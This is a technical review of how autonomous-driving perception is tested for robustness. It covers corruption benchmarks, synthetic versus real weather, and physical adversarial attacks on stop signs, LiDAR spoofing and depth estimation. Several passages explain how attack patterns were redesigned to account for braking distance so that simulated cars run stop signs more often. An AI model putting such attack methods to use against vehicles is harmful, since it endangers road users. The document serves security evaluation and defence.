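Converting perturbation budgets to a common measure does not rank them consistently, because the ranking depends on the measure chosen. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, changing all 4.32 million values of a nuScenes image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 65. A patch that covers 1% of the image can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 208. The patch can therefore be about three times as large in ℓ2 norm and 32 times as large in its biggest change to a single value, but it affects only a hundredth as many pixels.

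Norms are even less informative for point clouds. Moving all 34,000 points of an average nuScenes scan by 10 centimetres has the same ℓ2 norm as moving one point by 18 metres. Moving all the points might disturb every object in the scene, while moving one would probably have no effect.

Attacks with the same type of budget may be given different amounts. At each severity level, Zhuo and colleagues give the C&W (Carlini and Wagner) attack four times the pixel budget of PGD. At the highest level, they also give it 100 steps, compared with 15 for PGD. C&W did more damage to all four camera models in their segmentation test, but this does not show that it is a better search method.

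Researchers could put different threat models on one scale by estimating the equipment, access, time and number of queries that each attack needs. LiDAttack needs about 20,000 runs of the detector per object, while laser spoofing needs no queries but requires equipment aimed at a moving car. Such estimates would help a manufacturer decide which attacks to defend against first, but they would go out of date quickly, since a difficult attack becomes easy once someone publishes the code.

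Physical plausibility is more useful for ruling out some perturbation budgets than for comparing the rest. LiDAR measurements are accurate to a few centimetres, so a shift of 2 centimetres is within normal error and a shift of 50 centimetres is not. But researchers can't use plausibility to judge whether a plausible patch is stronger or weaker than a plausible group of false points.

The most practical option is to measure the score at many budgets and publish the whole curve. The units still differ between attacks, but the ratio between two models' budgets has no unit, so it can be compared across attacks. Suppose detector A's AP halves when points move by 4 centimetres or when the attacker adds 60 points, and detector B's halves at 8 centimetres or 30 points. B then tolerates twice the shift but half as many added points. A test at one budget could miss this, as both detectors might look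 robust at 1 centimetre and fail at 30. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* ran into the problem of models failing at the usual pixel budget.

### Severity levels are not a scale

Dong, Thakkar and colleagues give most of their severity levels in physical units, which shows how little two corruptions at the same level may have in common. At level 3, one corruption leaves the LiDAR with 4 of its 32 beams, and another removes all six camera images. BEVFusion's mAP fell from 69.2 to 12.1 with the reduced LiDAR, but only to 62.6 without the camera images. The LiDAR setting is uncertain, however, because the settings table gives 4 beams at level 3 while the results table labels the test "8-beams".

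Adjusting the severity levels would not fully solve this, because the same corruption can affect one model much more than another. In the 27-corruption KITTI-C, one corruption deletes up to 30% of the LiDAR points, while crosstalk displaces up to 2%. 3DSSD, which works on raw points, lost an average of 0.4 AP on easy cars under deletion and 46.7 under crosstalk, while PV-RCNN lost 0.1 and 1.6. No choice of levels could make these two corruptions equally severe for both detectors.

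Uneven steps between severity levels also distort averages. Zhuo and colleagues average over three darkness levels, but the two darkest are nearly the same, multiplying pixel values by 0.325 and 0.3. The average therefore counts a very dark image twice and a slightly dark one once. Physical units let another team reproduce a setting and notice problems like this one, though they do not make corruptions equally severe.

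### Models that trained on the test

Papers also differ in how many of the test perturbations their models saw in training. In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) built a test set from RoboBEV's corruptions and those of Kong and colleagues, but trained their fusion detector only on clean nuScenes data. The table compares this approach with other recent work.

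| Work | Perturbations seen in training |
|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | none |
| *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* | none |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 5 of the 10 tested |
| Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, main test | all 8 tested |
| *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* | all types in the suite, in pretraining the image encoder |

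Zhuo and colleagues trained RESBev, their add-on for camera models, on FGSM, PGD, fog, brightness and lost frames. They held back C&W, snow, crashed cameras, noise and darkness for testing. The table shows the average IoU for vehicles on a map seen from above.

| Model | Clean | Five perturbations used in training | Five held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.03 | 9.96 | 9.17 |
| LSS with RESBev | 33.31 | 29.02 | 28.82 |
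| BEVFormer | 46.70 | 23.42 | 24.55 |
| BEVFormer with RESBev | 47.01 | 38.82 | 39.48 |

Separating the perturbations used in training from those held back is good practice, and the gains are as large on the second group as on the first. But the held-back perturbations are fairly similar to the training ones. Darkness and brightness both multiply the pixel values, C&W and PGD both search for small pixel changes, and crashed cameras and lost frames both replace whole images. Holding back an entire family, such as all attacks or all camera failures, would be a harder test.

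The gain of about 19 points for LSS also combines the effect of the add-on with that of training on damaged images. Zhuo and colleagues could have separated the two by training plain LSS on the same five perturbations. Until someone does this, RESBev's scores do not belong in the same ranking as those of models trained only on clean data. With RESBev, LSS scored between 28.27 and 28.42 under eight of the ten perturbations, from fog to crashed cameras. Because the type of damage hardly affected these scores, it is hard to judge how much it mattered which types the model had seen in training.

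Dong, Thakkar and colleagues trained a small module that corrects the combined features of a fusion detector, and left the detector unchanged. They corrupted about half of the training samples, using the same eight corruption types as the main test. The module raised BEVFusion's mAP by 4.4 points in low light and by 1.2 points with the cameras missing. These gains are modest given the overlap between training and test corruptions.

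The same team reports a much larger gain in the fog of the 27-corruption set, from 54.1 to 67.9, although fog was not one of the eight types. Their simulated rain on the lens includes haze, which may have helped. The 54.1 baseline also matches the 2023 figure, whereas they reran BEVFusion for the main test, so part of the gain could come from a different version of the detector. Their NDS values are best ignored, because the NDS of UniBEV with the module rises from 57.2 on clean data to 66.5 with a quarter of the LiDAR's view missing, while its mAP falls from 65.3 to 60.7.

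### Does robustness to corruptions predict robustness to attacks?

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* offers only limited evidence that models that withstand corruptions also withstand attacks, which would let researchers skip one of the two tests. For the segmentation models, it describes a positive but not strong correlation between the two kinds of robustness, and only for attacks with an ℓ2 budget. Its summary table calls the correlation strong, which does not match its discussion. For detectors, it found no correlation.

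Clean performance may explain some of the correlation in segmentation, because better models tend to score higher on every test. *Partial correlation* removes this shared influence. If c is the score under corruption, a the score under attack and 0 the clean score, then

$$r_{ca\cdot 0}=\frac{r_{ca}-r_{c0}\,r_{a0}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{c0}^{2})(1-r_{a0}^{2})}}$$

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation. If clean performance had a correlation of 0.8 with both scores, the two scores would have a correlation of 0.64 with each other even if they had nothing else in common, and the partial correlation would be zero.

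The lack of a correlation for detectors is also weak evidence. The detectors' worst-case scores under corruption were so low that *SemSegBench & DetecBench* is cautious about drawing conclusions from them. The detector comparison also used attacks with an ℓ∞ budget, and these attacks showed no correlation for segmentation models either. The apparent difference between detection and segmentation may therefore come from the type of budget.

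Zhuo and colleagues' results allow a small comparison on driving data. The table shows the share of clean IoU that each camera model kept without RESBev.

| Model | Fog | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| LSS | 30% | 28% |
| SimpleBEV | 31% | 21% |
| GaussianLSS | 57% | 18% |
| BEVFormer | 54% | 40% |

GaussianLSS and BEVFormer were about equally robust to fog, but BEVFormer kept more than twice as much of its score under the PGD attack. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation, but they show that robustness to fog doesn't guarantee robustness to an attack. Results under one corruption seem to be a better predictor of results under another. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found a high correlation across detectors between performance under the 15 image corruptions from ImageNet-C and performance under corruptions that take scene depth into account.

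Robustness also transfers less well between datasets than clean performance does. In the same benchmark, clean mIoU on ADE20K correlates strongly with clean mIoU on Cityscapes, but results under ℓ2 attacks and under corruptions correlate only weakly between the two datasets, so a robustness ranking on everyday scenes is a poor substitute for a test on street scenes.

### What a paper needs to report

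For another team to compare its results with a published paper's, the paper should state:

- whose test set it uses and in which version, with every corruption type and the physical or program setting behind each level;
- the matching rule, the classes, the range of distances and the number of merged scans;
- where the model's weights come from, and which perturbations the model saw at any stage of training, including pretraining;
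- what the attacker knows and wants, the number of steps or queries, and the scores at several budgets;
- the clean score and the separate score for each class, perturbation and level.

The separate scores are the most useful item, because a reader can calculate any average or baseline-relative score from them but cannot recover them from an average. For detectors, publishing the predicted boxes would be even better, because another team could apply a different matching rule to them without access to the model or the attack program.

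## Whether synthetic tests predict performance in real conditions

A synthetic test can rank models correctly and still give a wrong estimate of how much performance they lose in real conditions. Suppose three models score 60, 50 and 40 in simulated fog and 30, 25 and 20 in real fog. The scores correlate perfectly, but every model scores twice as high in simulation as in real fog. The ranking is enough to choose between models, but deciding whether a car can drive in fog requires knowing the size of the loss.

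There is more evidence on whether synthetic tests predict how methods rank than on whether they predict the size of errors. *Failure or Drift?* (2026) studies software that builds a map from a single camera and locates the camera in it. It checks only whether methods fail in the same way and keep the same order in synthetic and real conditions, without assuming that their errors will be equal.

### Segmentation models on ACDC

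*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes against both synthetic and real conditions. The synthetic test applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at level 3, to Cityscapes validation images. The real test used ACDC, a set of street images recorded in fog, rain and snow and at night. The paper lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for Cityscapes, some of them run at two crop sizes.

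| Synthetic score | Real score | Correlation | Rough 95% interval | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

The last two columns are calculated from the correlations, on the assumption of 26 independent models with normally distributed scores. For a correlation r, the share of pairs that keep their order is then

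$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of zero gives 50%, the same as chance. The real intervals are wider, because six of the models are different sizes of SegFormer and five are different sizes of InternImage.

The low figure for night is unsurprising because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images lighter, which is closer to over-exposure than to darkness. None of the 15 corruptions simulates rain. The fog corruption ignores distance, which may be why it predicts real fog so poorly. The frost corruption, which lays a picture of frost over the image, predicted real fog better than the fog corruption did. That could be luck, since 15 corruptions and four real conditions allow 60 pairings, and a few unrelated ones will match well.

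General model quality may explain part of the 0.759 correlation, because a better network tends to score higher on every test. A correlation of 0.87 between clean mIoU and each of the two scores would be enough to produce it. Backbone type could have a similar effect. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found that models with transformer backbones are much more robust to corruptions than models with convolutional ones. If transformer models also do better on ACDC, the gap between the two groups would create a correlation even if the synthetic test could not rank the models within either group.

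The weak results for fog and brightness count against this explanation. Both corruptions change the whole image but leave its local structure intact, so scores under them probably stay fairly close to clean scores. If clean scores predicted real performance well, the fog and brightness scores should have predicted it too. Agnihotri and colleagues could settle this question without running more models, by reporting the correlation between clean mIoU and ACDC mIoU. If that correlation is also about 0.76, the corruptions add little predictive value beyond the clean score.

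The average across synthetic corruptions is good enough for a first selection among very different models, but it would put roughly one pair in four in the wrong order. Most of those pairs would have similar scores, which is where a buyer or a researcher most needs help. The correlations do not support using synthetic fog or brightness to choose a model for real fog or night. Agnihotri and colleagues go too far when they conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that "we do not need to go into the wild to capture images". In the same paper they also call the corruptions "not universally reliable", which fits the table better. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* also reports a strong correlation between real and synthetic corruptions, but it repeats the same analysis and is not a second confirmation.

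In *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on multiple-choice questions about driving videos, MiniCPM-V 4.5 did better than the 8-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Reason2 in simulated rain, snow, night and fog, but worse in all four real conditions. One such reversal is weak evidence that synthetic tests predict real performance poorly. The benchmark covers 23 open-weight models, which make 253 pairs, and about 36 of those pairs would swap order even if synthetic and real scores had a correlation of 0.9. A swap in all four conditions is hard to attribute to chance, but the real clips came from different datasets than the synthetic ones, and people wrote or revised their questions, while a program generated the questions for the synthetic clips. The reversal may come from these differences rather than the weather.

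### How large the real losses are

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), which introduced Cityscapes-C, also tested whether its results carried over to real weather. For both Cityscapes and BDD100K, it trained three versions of the Faster R-CNN detector: one on ordinary images, one on images repainted with the textures of paintings, and one on both. BDD100K labels its images by weather and time of day, and the detectors for that dataset were trained only on clear-weather or daytime images. The table gives average precision (AP).

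| Training images | Cityscapes-C, mean | BDD100K rain | BDD100K snow | BDD100K night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 21.5 |
| Repainted | 14.7 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 16.8 |
| Both | 17.2 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

The detector trained on both ordinary and repainted images scored highest on every test, and the paper takes this as evidence that synthetic and natural robustness are connected. But on Cityscapes-C, the detector trained only on repainted images scored 2.5 points higher than the one trained only on ordinary images, while in real conditions it scored 4.7 to 6.6 points lower. A developer choosing between these two by their mean score on Cityscapes-C would have picked the one that did worse in real conditions.

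Both the drop in accuracy and the gain from training on repainted images were much larger on the synthetic test than in real conditions. With ordinary training, the detector kept 33% of its clean AP on Cityscapes-C, but 99% in real rain, 85% in snow and 72% at night. Training on repainted images as well added 5.0 points on the synthetic test and between 0.4 and 1.0 on the real ones. Part of the difference comes from the mix of corruptions, since Cityscapes-C also includes noise and blur at levels up to 5. Part of it comes from BDD100K, where images labelled "rainy" often show only a wet road. The paper's third test used Foggy Cityscapes, where the fog is simulated, so it can't show what happens in real fog.

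AP is also a poor guide to how a detector behaves at the confidence cut-off a car would use. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set the cut-off of YOLOv8x so that it would miss at most 20% of objects on clear days in BDD100K. With the same cut-off, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Lowering the cut-off for night brought misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car that braked for even a few of those would be undrivable, so the loss is more serious than the rise of 8 to 16 percentage points in misses suggests.

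### Whether simulated weather looks real

Some researchers check a simulation by comparing its output with recordings of real weather. For its LiDAR suite, *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* trained one classifier to recognise real snowy scans and another for real foggy scans, then tested both on simulated weather added to KITTI.

| Weather | Real scans | Accuracy on real validation scans | Accuracy on the simulated test |
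|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 24,292 | 99.11% | 97.13% |
| Fog | 1,787 | 80.00% | 92.60% |

The result shows that simulated snow shares at least one feature that separates real snow from clear air, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that the simulated weather is highly similar to real weather. A classifier that had learned to look for a cloud of stray points near the sensor would accept any simulation that produced one, even if the simulation got the effect of snow on distant cars wrong. The classifier also recognised simulated fog more reliably than real fog, so the simulated fog may be more uniform or more obvious than fog on a road. A harder test would train a classifier to tell real snow from simulated snow, where accuracy near 50% would mean that it could not distinguish them. Both sets would have to come from the same type of LiDAR, or the classifier could learn to recognise the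 sensor instead.

The paper also measures distances between the classifiers' internal features, and finds real and simulated snow much closer to each other (0.055) than either is to clean data (0.145). These measurements add little evidence because the paper first compresses the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a visualization method that does not preserve distances.

Rain is the clearest example of why a simulation that looks realistic may not predict real performance. Real rain changed the scans too little for a classifier to detect, so the paper compared real and simulated rain by eye and judged them highly similar. If real rain hardly changes a scan, the loss of about 26 points of AP in the suite's rain test probably comes from the simulation.

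*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, tunes its synthetic rain and snow so that two measures of appearance for each fall within the middle 80% of values found in real images, but states that this does not show whether robustness rankings carry over to real weather. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) trains a LiDAR detector on generated snow, on real snow from the Canadian dataset CADC, or on mixtures of data, using 4,000 scans each time. Real scans were the best training data. This comparison is more useful than one of appearance because it measures an effect on a detector, but it unfairly favors real scans if the test scans come from the same sensor and roads as the real training scans.

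### The limits of real test sets

Real recordings are the alternative to synthetic tests, but few exist. Most of the datasets below predate 2025, though WADS-3D comes from *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026).

| Dataset | Sensor | Size | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy Driving | camera | 101 images | only 33 have fine labels |
| DAWN | camera | 1,027 images | no official split into training and test data |
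| DENSE | camera, LiDAR | about 12,000 road samples, 1,500 from a fog chamber | much less usable fog than the total suggests |
| Boreas | LiDAR, camera | about 7,100 labelled frames | 4 rainy and 5 snowy scenes |
| CADC | LiDAR, camera | 7,000 LiDAR frames | 32-beam LiDAR |
| WADS-3D | LiDAR | 2,050 full scans, 30,104 cars | labels for cars only |

Small test sets give imprecise results. If a model finds the nearest car in half of 101 independent images, the 95% interval is about ±10 percentage points, and with 33 images it is ±17. Taylor and colleagues list an early result in which training on synthetic fog raised car AP from 30.5 to 35.3 on the 33 finely labelled images of Foggy Driving. A gain of 4.8 points on so few images could easily be chance. Even a large dataset may have few samples of a single condition. The DENSE team drove more than 10,000 kilometres, but *Diffusion-Based Restoration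 for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* tested its model on only 442 of the fog samples.

Because natural fog is rare, researchers often use artificial fog. *Fog-FWL* (2026) records the full shape of each returning LiDAR pulse to recover objects hidden by fog, and its real-world data so far contain only artificial fog. This method tests a real sensor, unlike adding fog to recorded scans with software, but a fog machine may not produce the same droplets as natural fog.

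Tests on real fog can also understate how much detection worsens, especially in the worst conditions, because people can label only what they can find in the recording. If fog hides four of ten cars from the annotator and the detector finds only the other six, its measured recall is 100%, though it missed 40% of the cars. Simulated fog avoids this problem because the labels come from the clear image.

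Real datasets also mix the effects of weather with those of everything else that changed between recordings. For example, Yang and Bos grouped the scans in WADS-3D and CADC by the number of points that came from falling snow, and tested five LiDAR detectors on each group. AP rose as the snow got heavier, whereas simulations show a steady loss.

Yang and Bos deleted the snow points and ran the detectors again. This improved AP on WADS-3D by 6.72% on average, so falling snow does harm detection, but the upward trend remained. Cars in the snowier scans had more LiDAR points on them. The correlation between snowfall and points per car was 0.82 on WADS-3D and 0.73 on CADC. Distance to the cars showed no significant trend on WADS-3D. Yang and Bos attribute the extra points to snow lying on the cars, which makes them slightly larger and scatters laser light back from angles at which smooth paint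 would reflect it away.

The explanation is plausible, and a separate controlled study by the same researchers found both effects on snow-covered cars. But the heavy snow may also have fallen on streets where cars were easier to see. Comparing cars with equal numbers of LiDAR points across the snowfall groups would at least show the effect of falling snow alone. Either way, the result shows a gap in the simulations, which add snow to the air but not to the cars. It also shows that tests on real data can be misleading about the effects of weather. Yang and Bos note that an earlier analysis, which found that vehicle detection fell by up to 50% in heavy snow, had merged four datasets recorded with different LiDARs. Differences between the sensors may explain some of that drop.

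### From simulated attacks to hardware

A digital adversarial patch is added to an image after the camera captures it, while a printed patch must still work after being printed and recorded by a camera. Athalye and colleagues printed only two objects, and the LiDAttack study tested its printed shapes on different targets and in different surroundings from its digital attacks, so neither study properly measures the difference in effectiveness between digital and physical attacks.

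To test whether a patch's digital success predicts its physical success, a tester would render each patch into photographs of a scene, then print it and photograph it from the same positions, with an unoptimised patch as a control in both cases. Liao and colleagues did something close to this when they checked simulated electromagnetic interference. For patches, the comparison would need many different designs, because testing a single patch can show how much success is lost in printing, but not whether the strongest digital patch is still the strongest on paper. This is doubtful, because a search that doesn't account for printing or distance can produce patches that depend on fine detail a camera will never record.

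ATLAS, the LiDAR spoofing benchmark, uses hardware measurements to set the rates at which spoofing removes points. Zhang and colleagues applied these rates to Waymo's LiDAR, although the measurements came from other sensors. The simulation also deletes each point independently, which thins the car evenly, whereas a real attack might leave a solid patch of points. The success rate excludes scans where the attack failed to fire, so it overstates what an attacker would achieve. If a laser fires on 70% of scans and hides the car on 90% of those, the success rate is 90%, but the car disappears in only 63% of all scans.

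The evidence for the injection attacks is weaker. Hardware experiments supplied the number of false points, but the simulation places them exactly where they would lie on a real car, in every attacked scan. A real spoofer has to time each pulse and will misplace or lose some points. In other ways the simulation is too mild. Its hardest setting uses 500 to 1,000 points, while one laser device injected up to 4,200. That device produced false detections 51% to 98% of the time on two older detectors. In another experiment, 1,000 points arranged as a plain wall were enough to trigger emergency braking. Under ATLAS's scoring, a wall would count as a success only if the detector drew a box that matched the phantom car.

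These errors have opposing effects, so the true success rates could be higher or lower than the simulated ones. The ranking of detectors is also uncertain, because random errors in the position of the false points might reduce a phantom's success more against a detector that relies on fine shape than against one that averages points over large cells. Zhang and colleagues leave checking the simulated results against real attacks to future work and call it important. A team could start by recording spoofed scans with a stationary LiDAR, reproducing the same attacks in the simulator, and running all nine detectors on both. The detectors would need retraining for that LiDAR, since the published versions were trained on data from Waymo's.

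## From perception errors to driving errors

A car can miss a stop sign in many frames and still stop for it, but misses at the wrong moment can make it drive past the line even if it detects the sign in most frames. Researchers call a result about the detector alone *component-level* and a result about the car's behaviour, such as a crash or a traffic violation, *system-level*. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) links the two levels with a graph that shows the conditions under which a sensor error passes from perception through planning and control to a physical effect.

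### One stop sign, step by step

Suppose a car with a camera that takes 20 frames per second approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second). The car moves 0.67 metres between frames. A sticker on the sign makes the detector miss the sign in some frames.

Tracking follows detection and links detections across frames. A tracker typically starts a track after H detections in a row and deletes it after R misses in a row. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, uses H = 4 and R = 6. If the detector finds the sign from 30 metres onwards, the tracker starts a track at 28 metres. The sticker then has to hide the sign for six consecutive frames, or 4 metres of driving, before the tracker deletes the track.

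Other sources may compensate for a missed stop sign. LiDAR can detect an object at the roadside, but not its colour. If a stored map lists the sign, the car could stop without detecting it, but maps may not include recent changes, such as temporary signs at roadworks.

The planner decides where to stop, and the controller applies the brakes. A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a takes v²/2a metres to stop. From 30 miles per hour, that is 26 metres with gentle braking (3.4 metres per second squared) and 15 metres with hard braking (6 metres per second squared). If the sign stays hidden until the car is 20 metres away, the car can still stop in time. If it stays hidden until 12 metres, the car crosses the line at about 6 metres per second even if it brakes hard at once. Crossing the line is a traffic violation, but it leads to a crash only if someone else is in the junction.

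### Hidden signs and traffic violations

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from detectors make a car run the signs. They used three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE), which place printed patterns on the sign, and four detectors (YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN). They filmed printed signs on a real road and measured how often each detector found the sign in nine distance bands. A simulated car with a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers then drove towards a sign, while the simulation randomly dropped detections to match the measured rates.

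The attack success rate at component level ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%. The car never ran the altered sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour in cases where it also stopped for the unaltered one. Each combination had ten runs, and ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26%.

The detection rates, in per cent, make the zero less surprising.

| Distance | YOLOv2, plain sign | YOLOv2, RP2 | YOLOv5, plain sign | YOLOv5, FTE |
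|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100 | 58.2 | 100 | 91.2 |
| 5–10 m | 100 | 90.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10–15 m | 71.3 | 76.2 | 100 | 100 |
| 15–20 m | 31.3 | 34.6 | 100 | 99.7 |
| 20–25 m | 0 | 0.1 | 98.7 | 88.2 |
| 25–30 m | 0 | 0 | 89.4 | 48.4 |
| 30–35 m | 0 | 0 | 52.3 | 3.9 |
| 35–40 m | 0 | 0 | 25.3 | 0 |
| 40–45 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The component-level success rate is the average share of misses over the nine bands. For YOLOv2, this average is 71.2% with the RP2 attack, but it is already 66.4% for the plain sign because YOLOv2 cannot detect any sign beyond about 20 metres. The attack added less than five points, all of them within 10 metres of the sign. For YOLOv5, the attack raised the average from 26.0% to 41.0%, but mostly through misses beyond 25 metres, and a car braking hard from 35 miles per hour needs only about 20 metres to stop. Much of the gap between the component and system results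 in this study therefore arises because the component score includes signs too far away to detect.

The zero also depends on hard braking. With gentle braking from 35 miles per hour, the car committed violations in 20% of runs under the original FTE attack with Apollo's tracker settings, and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving package. Wang, Luo and colleagues give no rate for the plain sign under gentle braking. The car would have needed 36 metres to stop, and at that distance YOLOv5 detected even the plain sign in only a quarter of frames, so the attack may not have caused all of these violations.

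Dropping each detection independently probably also biases the test in the car's favour. Suppose the detector misses the sign 60% of the time over 20 frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least six in a row, enough for Apollo's tracker to delete the sign's track, is 29%. If the same miss rate comes from one block of 12 consecutive misses, the tracker is certain to delete the track.

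Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's motion and braking distance. Earlier attacks had trained their patterns on all sign sizes equally. But a car at constant speed records far more frames in which the sign is small, and the number of frames at an apparent size of s pixels is proportional to 1/s². The new design samples sign sizes in that proportion. It also concentrates on distances between the farthest point at which the detector finds the sign and the minimum braking distance.

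Violations rose from zero to around 70% on average. The redesigned FTE attack on YOLOv5 had a component-level success rate of 62.3%, lower than that of the original RP2, yet the car ran the stop sign in 80% of runs at 30 miles per hour and in all runs at 35. At 25 miles per hour the car always stopped, but adding a further term to the optimisation raised violations to 10%.

The conclusion that existing attacks have no system-level effect holds only for stop signs. An existing adversarial T-shirt, which hides its wearer, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned version did so in 82%. There is no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes to compare these with.

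*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) gives this gap as a central reason for testing on real hardware.

### Cars that remember signs

Commercial cars can have a much longer memory than a tracker. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the same three attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They computed the patterns on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN because they had no access to the cars' software. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. This made 30 combinations of attack, source model, car and sign. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when it should have, so the test did not measure braking.

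Two combinations succeeded in all three of their runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised altered speed-limit signs. With only three runs each, their 100% success rate is compatible with a true rate as low as 37%.

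To test memory, the team placed a sign in view of a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, although a tracker usually drops an object within three seconds.

When a car remembers the signs it detects, hiding a sign becomes harder and inventing one becomes easier, because a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could register the sign, while a false sign has to work only once. If frames are independent and an attack hides a sign in 90% of them, the chance that it hides the sign in all of 20 frames is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If a false sign has a 10% chance of being detected in each frame, the chance that it is detected at least once in 20 frames is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

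Real frames are not independent, since consecutive frames show the sign at nearly the same size and in the same light. If all 20 frames succeed or fail together, the two probabilities become 90% and 10%. The probability of hiding the sign for a whole approach can also be lower than the calculation for independent frames gives. If the pattern always fails in the same two frames, at the distance where the detector works best, it still hides the sign in 90% of frames, but the car registers the sign on every approach.

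Wang, Xie and colleagues work with stretches of road instead of single frames. If d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v its speed and t the time it needs to memorise a sign, it has d/(vt) chances to do so. With success rates hᵢ for hiding and aᵢ for false signs in n distance bands, the system-level rates are

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{\,d/(nvt)},\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

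The table gives the results for hiding attacks with white-box access, averaged over three speeds and over memorising times from 0.05 seconds to 1 second.

| Attack | Average over distance bands | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB also has a version that creates false signs. It was less effective than the hiding version by the older measure, but it is more effective when memory is taken into account, with a SysAA of 87.6%.

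These figures depend heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. For RP2 at 30 miles per hour, the formula gives about 15% if memorising takes one second and 2% if it takes half a second. The formula still assumes that the stretches of road are independent.

Memory probably explains less of the commercial result than Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest. The one car that had dropped the sign after 20 seconds resisted every attack, while the only car the attacks fooled had memory. A better explanation would be that the attack patterns transfer badly to unfamiliar software. The test speed may also have made the attacks look weak. The cars drove at 5 miles per hour on a car-park roof, which gave them six times as long to register the sign as they would have had at 30.

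### Sun, fog and an altered sign

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, from the US standards institute NIST, measures whether detectors recognise a stop sign before the car has to brake. The NIST study calculates the stopping distance D in metres from the speed s in kilometres per hour, the reaction time r in seconds and the friction coefficient f of the road:

$$D=\frac{s\,r}{3.6}+\frac{s^{2}}{250\,f}$$

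The study runs five detectors on images from the CARLA simulator and averages their confidence scores for the sign. At 30 miles per hour on dry asphalt, an approach passes if the average reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres from the sign and does not fall below 0.75 afterwards. In the first three runs below, the researchers changed the sign's contrast, texture and colour.

| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Stays above 0.75 from about |
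|---|---|---|
| Altered sign, clear weather, high sun | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered sign, low sun ahead | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered sign, dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
| Plain sign partly behind an ambulance, clear weather | about 0 | 13.5 m |

Fog made the altered sign almost undetectable at the stopping distance, while low sun made no visible difference there. The study describes the low-sun run as having intense glare, but it sets the sun 10° below the horizon, which it treats elsewhere as night. In that run, confidence rose to 0.82 at 19.55 metres and fell back to 0.40 three metres later. A planner that relied on the current frame might release the brakes at that point, whereas a car that stores the signs it has detected would not.

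The pass mark is lenient in two ways. The formula implies braking at about 7.2 metres per second squared, which the NIST researchers call a comfortable stop but which is harder than the maximum of 6 in the 2023 stop-sign study. With gentle braking, the car would need 40 metres. The NIST study also uses the dry-road distance in heavy rain, although its formula gives 50.7 metres for a friction coefficient of 0.25. Averaging five detectors makes the results harder to apply to a real car, which would not normally run all five. An average of 0.40 could mean that two detectors were certain and three found nothing.

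The researchers ran 972 scenarios in one set and 1,056 in another, and selected the failures they describe. They say many scenarios went well but don't give the share that failed, so the examples show that such failures occur, but not how often. The simulated car also kept a constant speed whatever the detectors reported. In two further runs, a person drove a real vehicle at 25 miles per hour. A pedestrian partly blocked the sign in one of them, and average confidence was zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres.

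### Half a second of false depth

A false obstacle, like a false sign, can cause a driving error even if it appears only briefly. In a real driving test by Bhupathiraju and colleagues, half a second of their attack on stereo depth estimation triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack was feasible at speeds of up to 40 kilometres per hour.

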